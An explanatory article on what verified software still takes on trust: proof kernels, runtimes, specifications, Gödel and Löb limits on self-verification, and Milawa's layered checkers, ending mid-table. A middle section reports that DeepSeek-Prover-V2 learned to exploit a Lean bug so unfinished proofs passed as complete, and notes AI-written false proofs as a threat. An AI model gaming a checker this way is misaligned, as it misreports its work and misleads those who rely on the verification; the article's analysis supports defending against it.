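# Trusted bases in verified software, and how to check code written by AI

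## What a verified program still takes on trust

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its makers intended. Someone first writes a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do. A person or AI system then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and ACL2. Software verified in this way includes CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, an operating system kernel.

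A proof gives a much stronger guarantee than testing because it covers every input, not just those someone thought to try, but the guarantee has conditions. The CompCert compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates matches the source code. Yet Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) acknowledge in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that some of its past bugs could have produced incorrect code without warning. They attribute this to parts of the system that the proof takes for granted. Every verified program depends on such parts, and a very small program is enough to show most of them.

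### A theorem about reversing a list

Here is a function that reverses a list:

```
reverse []        = []
reverse (x :: xs) = reverse xs ++ [x]
```

The symbol `[]` stands for the empty list, `x :: xs` for a list with first element `x` and remainder `xs`, and `++` joins two lists. The function reverses a non-empty list by reversing the remainder and putting the first element at the end. The introductory tutorial for Isabelle applies the function to [True, False], gets [False, True], and then moves on to the theorem that reversing any list twice gives back the original, or `reverse (reverse xs) = xs`.

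The proof is by induction. The theorem holds for the empty list, so we need to show that if it holds for `xs`, it also holds for `x :: xs`. Unfolding the definition once turns `reverse (reverse (x :: xs))` into `reverse (reverse xs ++ [x])`. The assumption is about `reverse (reverse xs)`, so it can't be applied while the `++ [x]` is there. Lecture notes for an Indiana University course, *CSCI H343 Data Structures Fall 2025* (2025), lead students to this same obstacle. The proof needs a lemma, `reverse (ys ++ [x]) = x :: reverse ys`, which requires a small induction of its own. The lemma turns `reverse (reverse xs ++ [x])` into `x :: reverse (reverse xs)`, which equals `x :: xs` by the assumption.

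A learner in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of the Lean community's forum, got stuck on the same theorem for a different reason. The learner's definition left out the inner call to `reverse`, so it only moved the first element to the end. On a two-element list this is the same as reversing, so the Isabelle tutorial's test would have passed. On [1, 2, 3], two applications give [3, 1, 2], so the theorem is false for this definition and can't be proved.

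But the theorem has a gap too, because a function that returns its input unchanged also satisfies it. The test on `[True, False]` would catch that function even though the proof doesn't rule it out. A fuller specification requires that `reverse [x] = [x]` and that `reverse (xs ++ ys) = reverse ys ++ reverse xs`, and only true reversal meets both conditions. No proof checker would have flagged the gap, because the first theorem was true and its proof was correct.

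### Finding a proof and checking it

Thinking of the lemma took some insight, but a program can check the finished proof mechanically by comparing each step with a fixed list of rules. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare a formal proof to a certificate in cryptography. The search that produces it can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, as long as a small, reliable program checks the result. AI systems now do much of this searching. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, Stérin (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, given only a prompt, proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq proof about the busy beaver problem, a puzzle about how long small programs can run before they halt.

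The proof assistant's kernel is the small program that decides whether a proof is accepted. Rocq users rarely write proofs out in full. They call tactics, which are programs that build proofs. A tactic may contain bugs or call outside tools, but this doesn't affect correctness, Monniaux and Boulmé explain, because the tactic produces an explicit term that the kernel checks from scratch. Rocq treats a statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type, so its kernel is essentially a type checker.

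Two classic designs give a small program this power. The older comes from N.G. de Bruijn, who conceived Automath in 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes it as the first theorem prover that actually worked. In this design, the proof assistant writes down the complete low-level proof, including every use of every rule, and a separate checker goes through it. A system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it permits "independent checking by a small program", a definition by Barendregt and Wiedijk that Paulson (2022) quotes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. The great attraction is that somebody who distrusts the proof entirely can write the checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic.

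Storing proofs takes a lot of memory. In 1972, Robin Milner was using a proof assistant called Stanford LCF on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte, and the proofs soon filled it. In the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. To make sure that only a proof could produce a theorem, he made theorems a protected data type, usually called `thm`, whose only constructors are the axioms and the inference rules. One such rule might take the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and return the theorem "B". The programming language's type checker rejects any code that would make a `thm` in another way. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle follow this LCF design.

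Paulson insists that the LCF design is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, not a version of it. An LCF prover leaves no certificate, so anyone who doubts a theorem must trust the kernel that was running at the time and the language that protected its data type. The difference between the designs is smaller than this suggests, because an LCF prover can log its steps for another prover to replay. Davis and Myreen (2015) noted in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* that such replay was still difficult for proofs of tens of thousands of lines.

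People no longer need to read a machine-checked proof. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) bases the reader's belief on the experience of understanding a simple checker. Some checkers are much simpler than others. HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines, by Davis and Myreen's count, and Freer and Subramanian put Lean's at about 8,000. Coq's had around 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 lines of C when *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) appeared, which is a lot of code for anyone to understand by reading.

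### Five things taken on trust

Davis and Myreen consider a prover trustworthy if it never reports a false statement as proved, and they break this requirement into three properties.

The logic must be sound, meaning that everything it can prove is true. A single careless rule can make it unsound. For example, if a logic allowed the definition f(x) = 1 + f(x), a recursion that never ends, then f(0) would equal 1 + f(0). Some number would equal its own successor, which contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and every statement follows from a contradiction. Milawa, the Lisp-based prover that Davis and Myreen studied, therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the recursion stops. For the established logics, soundness is the least worrying of the three properties, because mathematicians have studied those logics for decades.

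The prover's source code must also implement that logic correctly. According to *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, nobody had found an inconsistency in the rules that Coq had implemented over 30 years, but at least once a year somebody reported that a bug in the code had let Coq accept a proof of "False". A bug that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement is called a soundness bug.

The runtime must also execute the source code correctly. A prover written in OCaml or Lisp depends on a compiler, a memory manager and libraries. Davis and Myreen measured source distributions of 15 to 50 megabytes for such language systems, while the critical code of the provers that run on them is a few thousand lines long. This layer can fail, though most people assume it works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified compression library with many generated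 inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime.

Davis and Myreen proved all three properties for Milawa and checked the proofs with a second prover, HOL4. Candle, a project for HOL Light, has since produced a verified kernel for higher-order logic. For dependent type theory, the family of logics behind Rocq and Lean, *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) reports that 30 years of effort have produced no equivalent.

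Even a perfect prover leaves two more things to trust in a verified program. The first is the specification, which may be wrong. The reversal theorem, for example, was too weak. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* gives another example, from CompCert. It defines a verified compiler as one that either reports an error or produces code that behaves as the source program does. A compiler that reports an error for every program meets this definition but is useless. Paulson worries less about specifications in mathematics, where the definitions usually come ready-made, than in fields where a formula has to match something in the world. His "personal bugbear" is computer security, where he has often seen people formalise a protocol in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted.

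The other is the model of the machine, because a proof about machine code is about a mathematical description of a processor. Davis and Myreen, following the computer scientist Tony Hoare, separate the exact question of whether a program would do the right thing on a machine that obeys its instruction set from the inexact question of whether the physical machine obeys it. Proof can settle only the exact question. If the description has an instruction wrong, the theorem is still true of the processor described, but may not be true of the real one.

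These five items form the core of what engineers call the trusted base, or trusted computing base (TCB). The term comes from computer security. *QED at Large* (2020) traces it to work by Rushby in 1981, and to the idea that the security of a whole system may depend on only some of its components being secure. For verified software, the trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verified claim to hold but that the proof does not establish. "Trusted" means relied upon, whether or not the reliance is wise. Each claim has its own trusted base. The claim that `reverse (reverse xs) = xs` follows from the definition of `reverse` depends on the logic, the kernel and the kernel's runtime. The claim that a certain laptop reverses lists correctly also depends on an adequate specification, an accurate model of the laptop's processor, and the compiler that translated the function, unless somebody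 has verified that compiler too.

Further proof can take an item out of the trusted base, but usually puts another in. Because of Davis and Myreen's work, a user of Milawa no longer has to trust its kernel on inspection alone, but has to trust HOL4 instead. Some items in the trusted base belong to the system's self-trust gap, the part of its reliability that it cannot establish by its own reasoning and must assume or have checked from outside. An unverified compiler is in the trusted base but need not be in the gap, since a proof could cover it. The soundness of a prover's own logic is in the gap, because of theorems by Gödel and Löb. The gap also includes the match between a specification and what somebody wanted, and between a processor model and a chip.

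### Errors met by accident and errors found by search

Coq had a critical bug every year, but Monniaux and Boulmé give a good reason for trusting CompCert's proof. For a Coq bug to do harm, a CompCert developer would have had to trigger it by mistake, in code innocent enough to pass inspection, and thereby get an incorrect optimisation accepted. The optimisation would also have had to go wrong so rarely that testing missed it. They call this "highly unlikely", assuming that CompCert's designers were not trying to cheat.

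The Coq developers reason in the same way. Their list of critical bugs, which Debian's *critical-bugs.md* reproduces, has a line for the risk each bug poses, though many entries have only a question mark there. The entry for an error in the check that recursive functions terminate reads "unprobable by chance". Another bug, still open in that version of the list, corrupts memory, but the developers expect little more than a crash from it "outside a deliberate attack". One exception is a bug that "could be exploited by mistake", in which Coq failed to save, in its compiled files, some of the constraints that keep paradoxes out of its logic. A developer found it when running Coq's separate checker over a large mathematical library. Overall, though, the list suggests that an honest author would almost never trigger these bugs.

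In January 2022, Paulson considered a dishonest author, a contractor who is paid for a verified operating system but cuts corners and hides it. He wrote that designing a proof assistant to guard against such a person "smacks of paranoia".

Three years later, Lean accepted unfinished proofs written by an AI model. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained the model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, to write Lean proofs using reinforcement learning with a binary reward for success (*deepseek prover v2 overview*). In a forum discussion titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a user noticed that two proofs in the company's paper did almost nothing. Both relied on `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a theorem that fits and, if it finds none, leaves a placeholder marking the proof as unfinished. Rute (2025) found that when `apply?` was combined with a certain type conversion, Lean 4.9.0 failed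 to report the placeholder and never sent the proof to the kernel. The model had learned to write proofs of that form, and at least three of its published solutions depended on the bug. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed it, but Rute did not know whether anybody had been aware of it before.

Rute at first called this a soundness bug, but the mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to the kernel, which had worked correctly. Massot was right about the term, but anyone who assumed that the kernel had accepted a proof because Lean reported no error would still have been misled.

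The episode can be explained without any intention to deceive. Freer and Subramanian make the same point about language models in general, observing that they find workarounds that compile, whether or not the workarounds are sound. The number of attempts explains much of this. Suppose that one attempt in a million triggers a bug in the checker by chance. Somebody who writes a thousand proofs in a career has about a 0.1% chance of ever triggering it. A training run of ten million attempts will trigger it about ten times, and each time the reward makes similar attempts more likely. If the statement to be proved is false or beyond the model's ability, exploiting the bug is also the only way to earn a reward.

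The DeepSeek case involved Lean's front end, but kernels have such bugs too, and people have begun to use AI to look for them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to discover a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, and the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), six days later, record another. That August, Red Hat (2026) listed a flaw in Rocq's kernel as a security vulnerability, numbered in the same public register as flaws in browsers and operating systems. Years earlier, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* had presented a checker for machine code from untrusted sources. It argued that a bug in the checker can be a security hole if the recipient does not trust the proof's author.

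People disagree about whether a false proof would get past reviewers. The essay *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* describes a bogus proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that exploited one of the kernel bugs. Everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, saw that it was a cheat. The essay's author is betting that some false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year, and his opponent is betting against it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* already recommends stricter checks for "malicious" proofs than for honest ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

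## Why a prover cannot establish its own soundness

Davis and Myreen proved Milawa sound in HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's. Milawa could not have proved its own logic sound, and HOL4 cannot prove the soundness of the higher-order logic it implements. These limits follow from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and a closely related one that Martin Löb proved in 1955. People often take these theorems to rule out more than they do.

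### Proofs as numbers

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. "T proves φ" means that the statement φ follows from the axioms of the theory T. Gödel encoded formulas and proofs as numbers, much as a computer stores a text file, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. Whether the number p encodes a correct proof of the formula with number n can then be checked mechanically. A theory with enough arithmetic can express any mechanically checkable question as a formula, and the formula for this one is written Prf(p, n). *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses it to define the provability predicate Prov(n) as "there is a p such that Prf(p, n)".

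The usual shorthand for "φ is provable in T", written as a formula of T, is □φ. The formula φ might be about prime numbers or compilers, while □φ is always about the existence of a proof. Three conditions connect them:

```
P1   If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
P2   T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
P3   T proves □φ → □□φ.
```

P1 holds because T can check any given proof by calculation. P2 holds because anyone with proofs of φ → ψ and φ can put them end to end and add ψ as a last line. P3 requires carrying out the argument for P1 inside T, which takes about a dozen pages of what the textbook calls "tedious tinkering".

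The theorems apply to consistent theories whose axioms a program can recognise and which contain enough arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the standard proofs of Gödel's theorem need roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system for reasoning about functions defined by simple recursions. A theory about sets or types also qualifies if it can interpret that much arithmetic, as the logics of all the major proof assistants can.

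### Löb's theorem, and Gödel's as a special case

One might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this only asserts that whatever T proves is so. Löb's theorem shows that the expectation is wrong: **if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

The proof resembles a joke proof that Santa Claus exists. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose this sentence is true. Then both the conditional and its first half hold, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is the sentence itself, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

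Arithmetic escapes the paradox because it has no formula for "true", as Alfred Tarski showed. It does have one for "provable", however, and a standard construction, the diagonal lemma, gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → φ. T can then reason as follows:

```
 1.  S ↔ (□S → φ)          diagonal lemma
 2.  □S → □(□S → φ)        from 1, by P1 and P2
 3.  □S → (□□S → □φ)       from 2, by P2
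 4.  □S → □□S              P3
 5.  □S → □φ               from 3 and 4
 6.  □φ → φ                the assumption
 7.  □S → φ                from 5 and 6
 8.  S                     from 1 and 7
 9.  □S                    from 8, by P1
10.  φ                     from 7 and 9
```

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥, a false statement such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, which in symbols is ¬□⊥. This is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. So if T proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. **A consistent theory that meets the conditions therefore cannot prove its own consistency.** Gödel's own proof instead used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability.

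Löb's theorem also covers every other statement φ. T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ, and then the implication is trivial because its conclusion is a theorem. For a conjecture that T cannot settle, T cannot even prove that the conjecture would be true if it had a T-proof.

ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, comes close to proving its own consistency. It has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many. For each finite selection of axioms, ZFC proves that the selection is consistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) adds that ZFC also proves that such a consistency proof exists for every finite selection. Since a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, ZFC could prove its own consistency if it could go from "there is a proof that this selection is consistent" to "this selection is consistent" for all selections at once. It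 cannot take that step, which is an instance of □φ → φ.

### Consistency, soundness and faithfulness

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. For example, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, gives a theory that is consistent but not sound. It is consistent because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. It is not sound because the new axiom is false. A checker for this theory would never accept a proof of 0 = 1, but it would accept a proof that PA is inconsistent.

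A new checker N is faithful to an older checker for T if N accepts only statements that T proves. Faithfulness does not guarantee that those statements are true.

| Claim | In symbols | Can T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| T is consistent | ¬□⊥ | No, if T is consistent |
| T is sound | □φ → φ, for every φ | Only for those φ that T already proves |
| N is faithful to T | N accepts φ → □φ, for every φ | Yes, for many checkers N |

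The same limits apply to a successor N that is at least as strong as T. If T could prove that N is consistent and that N accepts everything T proves, T would have proved its own consistency. No similar limit stops T from proving faithfulness, which is a claim about what two programs accept. In the simplest case, N is an exact copy of the old checker, and the claim reduces to □φ → □φ.

A proof of faithfulness is useful to someone who already trusts T. If N accepts φ, then T proves φ, and because this person trusts T, they can conclude that φ is true. The step from "T proves φ" to φ doesn't have to be proved in T. Milawa relies on this when it replaces its own checker.

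The implication □φ → φ also differs from a rule that lets someone who has proved □φ write down φ. If T is sound, the rule yields no new theorems, since a proof of □φ guarantees that a proof of φ exists. But anyone who adds the rule to a prover has to be careful about which proofs "provable" then covers. In the prover Nuprl, Allen and colleagues gave each use of such a rule a level, and a use at one level may rely only on proofs whose own uses of the rule are all at lower levels.

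### Proving a logic sound in a stronger one

Proving a logic consistent requires going beyond it in some respect. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) set out to verify the kernel of the HOL Light prover. He used HOL Light itself because he knew it best, although a prover with a stronger logic, such as Mizar, would have been the obvious tool. HOL Light's logic, higher-order logic (HOL), has variables for functions and sets as well as for individual objects. HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two results close to that one.

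In the first proof he dropped the axiom of infinity, which provides a type with infinitely many elements, from the logic under study. Without it, every type can stand for a finite set, because the basic type of individuals can have one element and the type of Booleans two, and there are only finitely many functions from one finite set to another. All these sets fit inside a single infinite set, which full HOL has, so full HOL proves that HOL without the axiom is consistent.

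In the second proof he kept the axiom of infinity and added a new axiom to the logic he was working in. With infinity, the types include the natural numbers, the sets of natural numbers, the sets of such sets, and so on, each larger than the last. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all. The new axiom asserts that there is a size, larger than that of the natural numbers, that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set. Ordinary set theory proves that such a size exists, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom.

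The first theorem is about a weaker logic than the one HOL Light uses, and the second depends on an axiom that HOL Light lacks. Harrison concedes that one could call both pointless. He replies that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and that such bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might accept a Boolean x and return a different variable, also named x, whose type α is still open. If a program replaces α by the Booleans without renaming either variable, the two become the same variable, and a constant function turns into one that returns its argument. Harrison proved that HOL Light's method of renaming prevents this error.

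A bug in HOL Light could have made it accept an invalid proof that the bug did not exist. Harrison thought it unlikely that an error nobody had met elsewhere would first show up in this proof. HOL Light could also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code.

Harrison had left out the rules for defining new constants and types. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues included them in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016). They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a formal semantics, and proved that the kernel's functions create only theorems valid in HOL. The later Candle prover belongs to the same line of work.

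They also handled the extra assumption differently. Harrison added a new axiom to the logic in which he did the second proof. Kumar and colleagues added no axioms to HOL4 and put the assumption into the theorem itself, where any reader can see it. Their theorem is roughly that HOL is consistent if there is a membership relation that obeys the usual axioms for building sets and some set is infinite under it.

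For HOL without infinity, they could prove the assumption too, by treating natural numbers as sets. The number n is a member of m if the nth binary digit of m, counting from zero on the right, is 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its members are 0 and 2. This relation satisfies all the axioms they needed except infinity, which fails because no number has infinitely many binary digits equal to 1.

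Their work shows which part of soundness can still be proved despite Gödel's theorem. They call a rule of inference sound if its conclusion holds in every model in which its premises hold, where a model is an interpretation that makes the axioms true. HOL4 can prove that HOL's rules are sound in this sense. But if HOL had no models, this result would be vacuously true and would not show that HOL's theorems are true. Showing that also requires a model, and the assumption of an infinite set is needed to supply one.

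### From "provable" to "true" inside HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, made this last step usable within a prover. For a given φ, their tool proves a theorem in HOL4 of the form "if φ is provable in HOL, then φ", under an additional assumption. The first φ is a piece of data, a formula of the "inner" HOL that Kumar and colleagues had formalised, while the second is an ordinary statement of the "outer" HOL, in which the user works.

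The earlier soundness theorem shows that if the inner formula is provable, it is true in every model of inner HOL. This does not yet establish φ, because a model may give the formula's symbols unexpected meanings. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore construct a model in which each type and constant in the formula has the same meaning as its outer counterpart. Their program proves this match separately for each formula, working up from its smallest parts. The program also works for false statements, where the result amounts to a theorem that the statement has no proof.

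The additional assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by joining fewer than that many smaller sets. Set theorists often work with such cardinals, but ZFC cannot prove that any exist, because one would provide a model of ZFC. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the assumption is stronger than they needed, but they chose it because mathematicians already know it well.

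An inner proof cannot use the assumption that justifies trusting it. If the inner proof assumes one inaccessible cardinal, the outer theorem has to assume two. In general, assuming n+1 inaccessible cardinals justifies trust in proofs that assume n.

Fallenstein and Kumar use this ladder in a design for software that replaces itself. In their example, an operating system installs a new version, which may contain a new replacement mechanism, only if it comes with a proof of safety. Safe(t, v) means that version v and its successors behave safely through t updates. The required proof must show that, for every t, the existence of t nested inaccessible cardinals implies Safe(t, v). Each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to prove safe. To cover any number of updates, the people who verify the first version have to assume any number of these cardinals. The stronger assumption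 that a Mahlo cardinal exists would justify this. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principle in HOL4 but left the self-replacing system to future work.

Alan Turing in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962 had already studied such ladders of theories. They started from a theory such as PA and repeatedly added the claim that whatever the theory so far proves is true. No theory on the ladder proves its own consistency. Moving to a stronger theory will not reassure a sceptic either, since anyone who doubts ZFC has at least as much reason to doubt a theory that extends it. A proof like Harrison's is therefore valuable mostly for what it establishes about the rules and the code.

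### An agent that has to approve its successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff encountered the same limit in a theory of self-modifying AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor.

Suppose that an agent A takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. A considers building B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T. Since A knows B's rule, it can prove that if B takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe. To approve B, A must also prove that the action is in fact safe. This again requires □φ → φ, which by Löb's theorem A has only for actions that it has already proved safe. A would have to work through B's possible actions in advance, which defeats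 the purpose of building a more capable successor. A could approve a B that reasons in a weaker theory, if T proves that theory sound, but B could then approve only something weaker still. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot affirm even the soundness of the reasoning it uses before the change, so the trouble does not come from anything new in B. The paper adds to arithmetic a predicate for what an agent may assert. This handles cases where one agent accepts another's judgement about a particular action. Self-modification is harder because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the second might make. The paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine, that could mean restricting which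 parts of its code it may rewrite.

Another response is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. The logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which is □φ → φ for every φ, and Löb's theorem then makes every φ provable. The common logic of belief assumes only that an agent never believes a contradiction, which is □⊥ → ⊥, but Löb's theorem then makes ⊥ provable. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem and, it argues, still describe human-like knowledge and belief.

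Other researchers have stopped requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, sketched positive results on that basis only in 2025. It studies agents that maximise expected utility and act as they would have wanted to commit to acting. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects its rewards. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one computation decides everything, so no part of the agent has to trust another. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, their first proof needs what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

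*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that estimate quantities from heuristic arguments and revise the estimates when better arguments arrive. Such a program might treat an argument that a good argument exists as if it were the good argument itself. The paper describes it as plausible that this form of self-trust avoids the limits that Löb's theorem places on provers, but does not prove it.

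Probabilistic trust is of little help to a proof checker, whose purpose is to accept only claims that come with a proof, though it may suit an agent that has to act under uncertainty.

### What a self-proof would be worth

Suppose HOL4 accepted a proof of the consistency of HOL, with no extra assumptions. By Gödel's theorem, either HOL would be inconsistent or HOL4 would have a soundness bug. Even if Gödel's theorem were false, such a proof would be poor evidence of consistency, because an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency.

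A checker that cannot prove its own soundness is not suspect for that reason, because every consistent prover with enough arithmetic has the same limit, whether its code is good or bad. Gödel's theorem is about what can be derived within a single system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, mathematicians can show many theories consistent by arguments that they generally accept.

Kumar and colleagues hope eventually to run the correctness proof of their kernel on that kernel. They admit that a broken prover might accept an incorrect proof about itself, so a successful run could not rule out a fault. They would still have high confidence in a prover that passed if there were also other evidence, such as short, readable code. In his thesis, *Self-compilation and self-verification* (2016), Kumar proposes this test as a benchmark for provers, just as compiling itself is a benchmark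 for a compiler. He accepts that there is a risk of infinite regress and that "a line must be drawn somewhere".

In the slides for his 2006 talk, Harrison described a "robust view": provers do have bugs, but these rarely lead to apparent proofs of real results, and mistakes in specifications are more likely. The one way he knew of to get around HOL Light's own protections came from OCaml, which at the time let a program alter a string after creating it. HOL Light stored the names in its formulas as strings, so code outside the kernel could change data that the kernel was supposed to protect. Harrison's model of the code was too simple to include this, but no theorem of logic, including Gödel's, prevented him from using a more detailed one.

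## Milawa: a prover that checks its own extensions

Some provers, such as ACL2, get through long proofs by taking large steps. ACL2 can rewrite a formula with hundreds of stored rules and report only the result. It does not write out a proof that a smaller program could check, so a bug anywhere in a lot of complicated code could let a false theorem through. LCF provers avoid this risk by reducing every large step to primitive steps, but doing so on every run takes time. Davis's doctoral thesis, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), presents Milawa, a simplified relative of ACL2. Davis proved once, in advance, that Milawa's code for large steps accepts only what the primitive steps could prove.

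### The logic and the first checker

Milawa's logic deals with natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, which Lisp programmers call conses. It has no types and no way to write "for all" or "there exists". A formula is an equation, or a combination of equations using "not" (¬) and "or" (∨), and it has to hold for all values of its variables. Most of the rules of inference are very simple. The example below needs only these two:

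```
Propositional schema    ¬A ∨ A
Cut                     from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, infer B ∨ C
```

With a few exceptions, every function a user defines in the logic is also a runnable Lisp program. Davis could therefore write the proof checker as a function in the logic, `logic.proofp`, which is about 800 lines long. A proof is a tree in which each node holds a formula, the name of the rule that yields it, and the proofs of the rule's premises. The function walks the tree and checks each node against its rule. Since the tree consists of pairs and symbols, the logic can describe proofs directly, without Gödel's encoding of proofs as numbers.

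The rest of the kernel is a loop that handles four commands. One proves a theorem, two define functions, and the fourth, `switch`, replaces `logic.proofp` with a checker the user has written.

### What a new checker has to satisfy

The kernel carries out a `switch` only if the user has already proved that the new checker is faithful to the original one. Davis calls this formula the fidelity claim:

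```
For all x, axioms, thms and atbl:
  if    new-proofp(x, axioms, thms, atbl)
  then  there is a p such that
          p has the form of a proof,
          logic.proofp(p, axioms, thms, atbl), and
          conclusion(p) = conclusion(x)
```

Here `x` is the proof the new checker has accepted, `axioms` and `thms` are the formulas it may use, and `atbl` lists the known functions and how many arguments each takes. In the notation used for Löb's theorem, the claim is "N accepts φ → □φ", where □φ means that φ has a proof by the original rules. Each new checker is compared with `logic.proofp`, however many switches came before it.

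The proof p only has to exist. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody ever has to generate it, and for a large step it might be too long to store. The claim also doesn't require the new checker to accept anything. Davis and Myreen remark that installing one that rejects every proof would be "perfectly safe, though not useful".

Because the logic has no "there exists", Davis expresses that part with a witness function. Under its axiom, the function returns a proof of φ if one exists. The axiom gives no method for finding the proof, so the Lisp version of the function stops with an error.

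### One new rule at level 2

Davis calls the original checker level 1. Level 2 adds 26 rules, one of which turns A ∨ B into B ∨ A. The original rules need two further steps to do this:

```
1.  A ∨ B      given
2.  ¬A ∨ A     propositional schema
3.  B ∨ A      cut, from 1 and 2
```

The level 2 checker accepts the change as one step. It only checks that the step has a single premise, that the premise and conclusion are both "or" formulas, and that the two sides are swapped.

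To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that takes a proof of A ∨ B and adds lines 2 and 3 to it. He calls such a function a builder, and he proved three theorems about it:

- If its input has the form of a proof, so does its output.
- Its output has the conclusion B ∨ A.
- If `logic.proofp` accepts its input, `logic.proofp` accepts its output.

The fidelity claim then follows by induction on the tree. Suppose level 2 accepts a proof, and the premises of its last step all have level 1 proofs. If the last step uses an original rule, adding it to those proofs gives a level 1 proof of the conclusion. If it swaps the two sides of an "or", the builder constructs a level 1 proof. The other 25 new rules have builders too, so every formula that level 2 accepts has a level 1 proof. Level 2 never runs the builders when it checks a proof.

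In HOL4, the same kind of shortcut is a program in the language ML, outside the logic, so HOL4 cannot reason about it directly. Milawa can reason about its builders because they are functions in its own logic. A builder can call other builders, and the proof about it then needs only the three theorems about each builder it calls.

Even for these modest rules, the level 1 proof of the fidelity claim took 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and filled 1.7 gigabytes. About 80% of the definitions and theorems came from general libraries. Davis and Myreen recall serious doubts early in the project about whether anyone could produce such a proof in practice.

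### From level 2 to level 11

Davis would have preferred to verify the whole prover with one level 1 proof, but it was far too large for his computers. Level 2 shortened the proof needed to verify level 3. For example, regrouping (A ∨ B) ∨ C as A ∨ (B ∨ C) takes eight steps at level 1 and one at level 2, and a long proof needs this regrouping many times. Once level 3 was verified, its rules shortened the proof for level 4, and so on. Each level had to shorten later proofs noticeably while remaining simple enough for the level below to verify.

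Davis and Myreen measured the effect by trying to build a proof of the same theorem at every level. The theorem is about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. At level 1, the attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
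| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling goals | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Records of reasoning from assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core of case splitting | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
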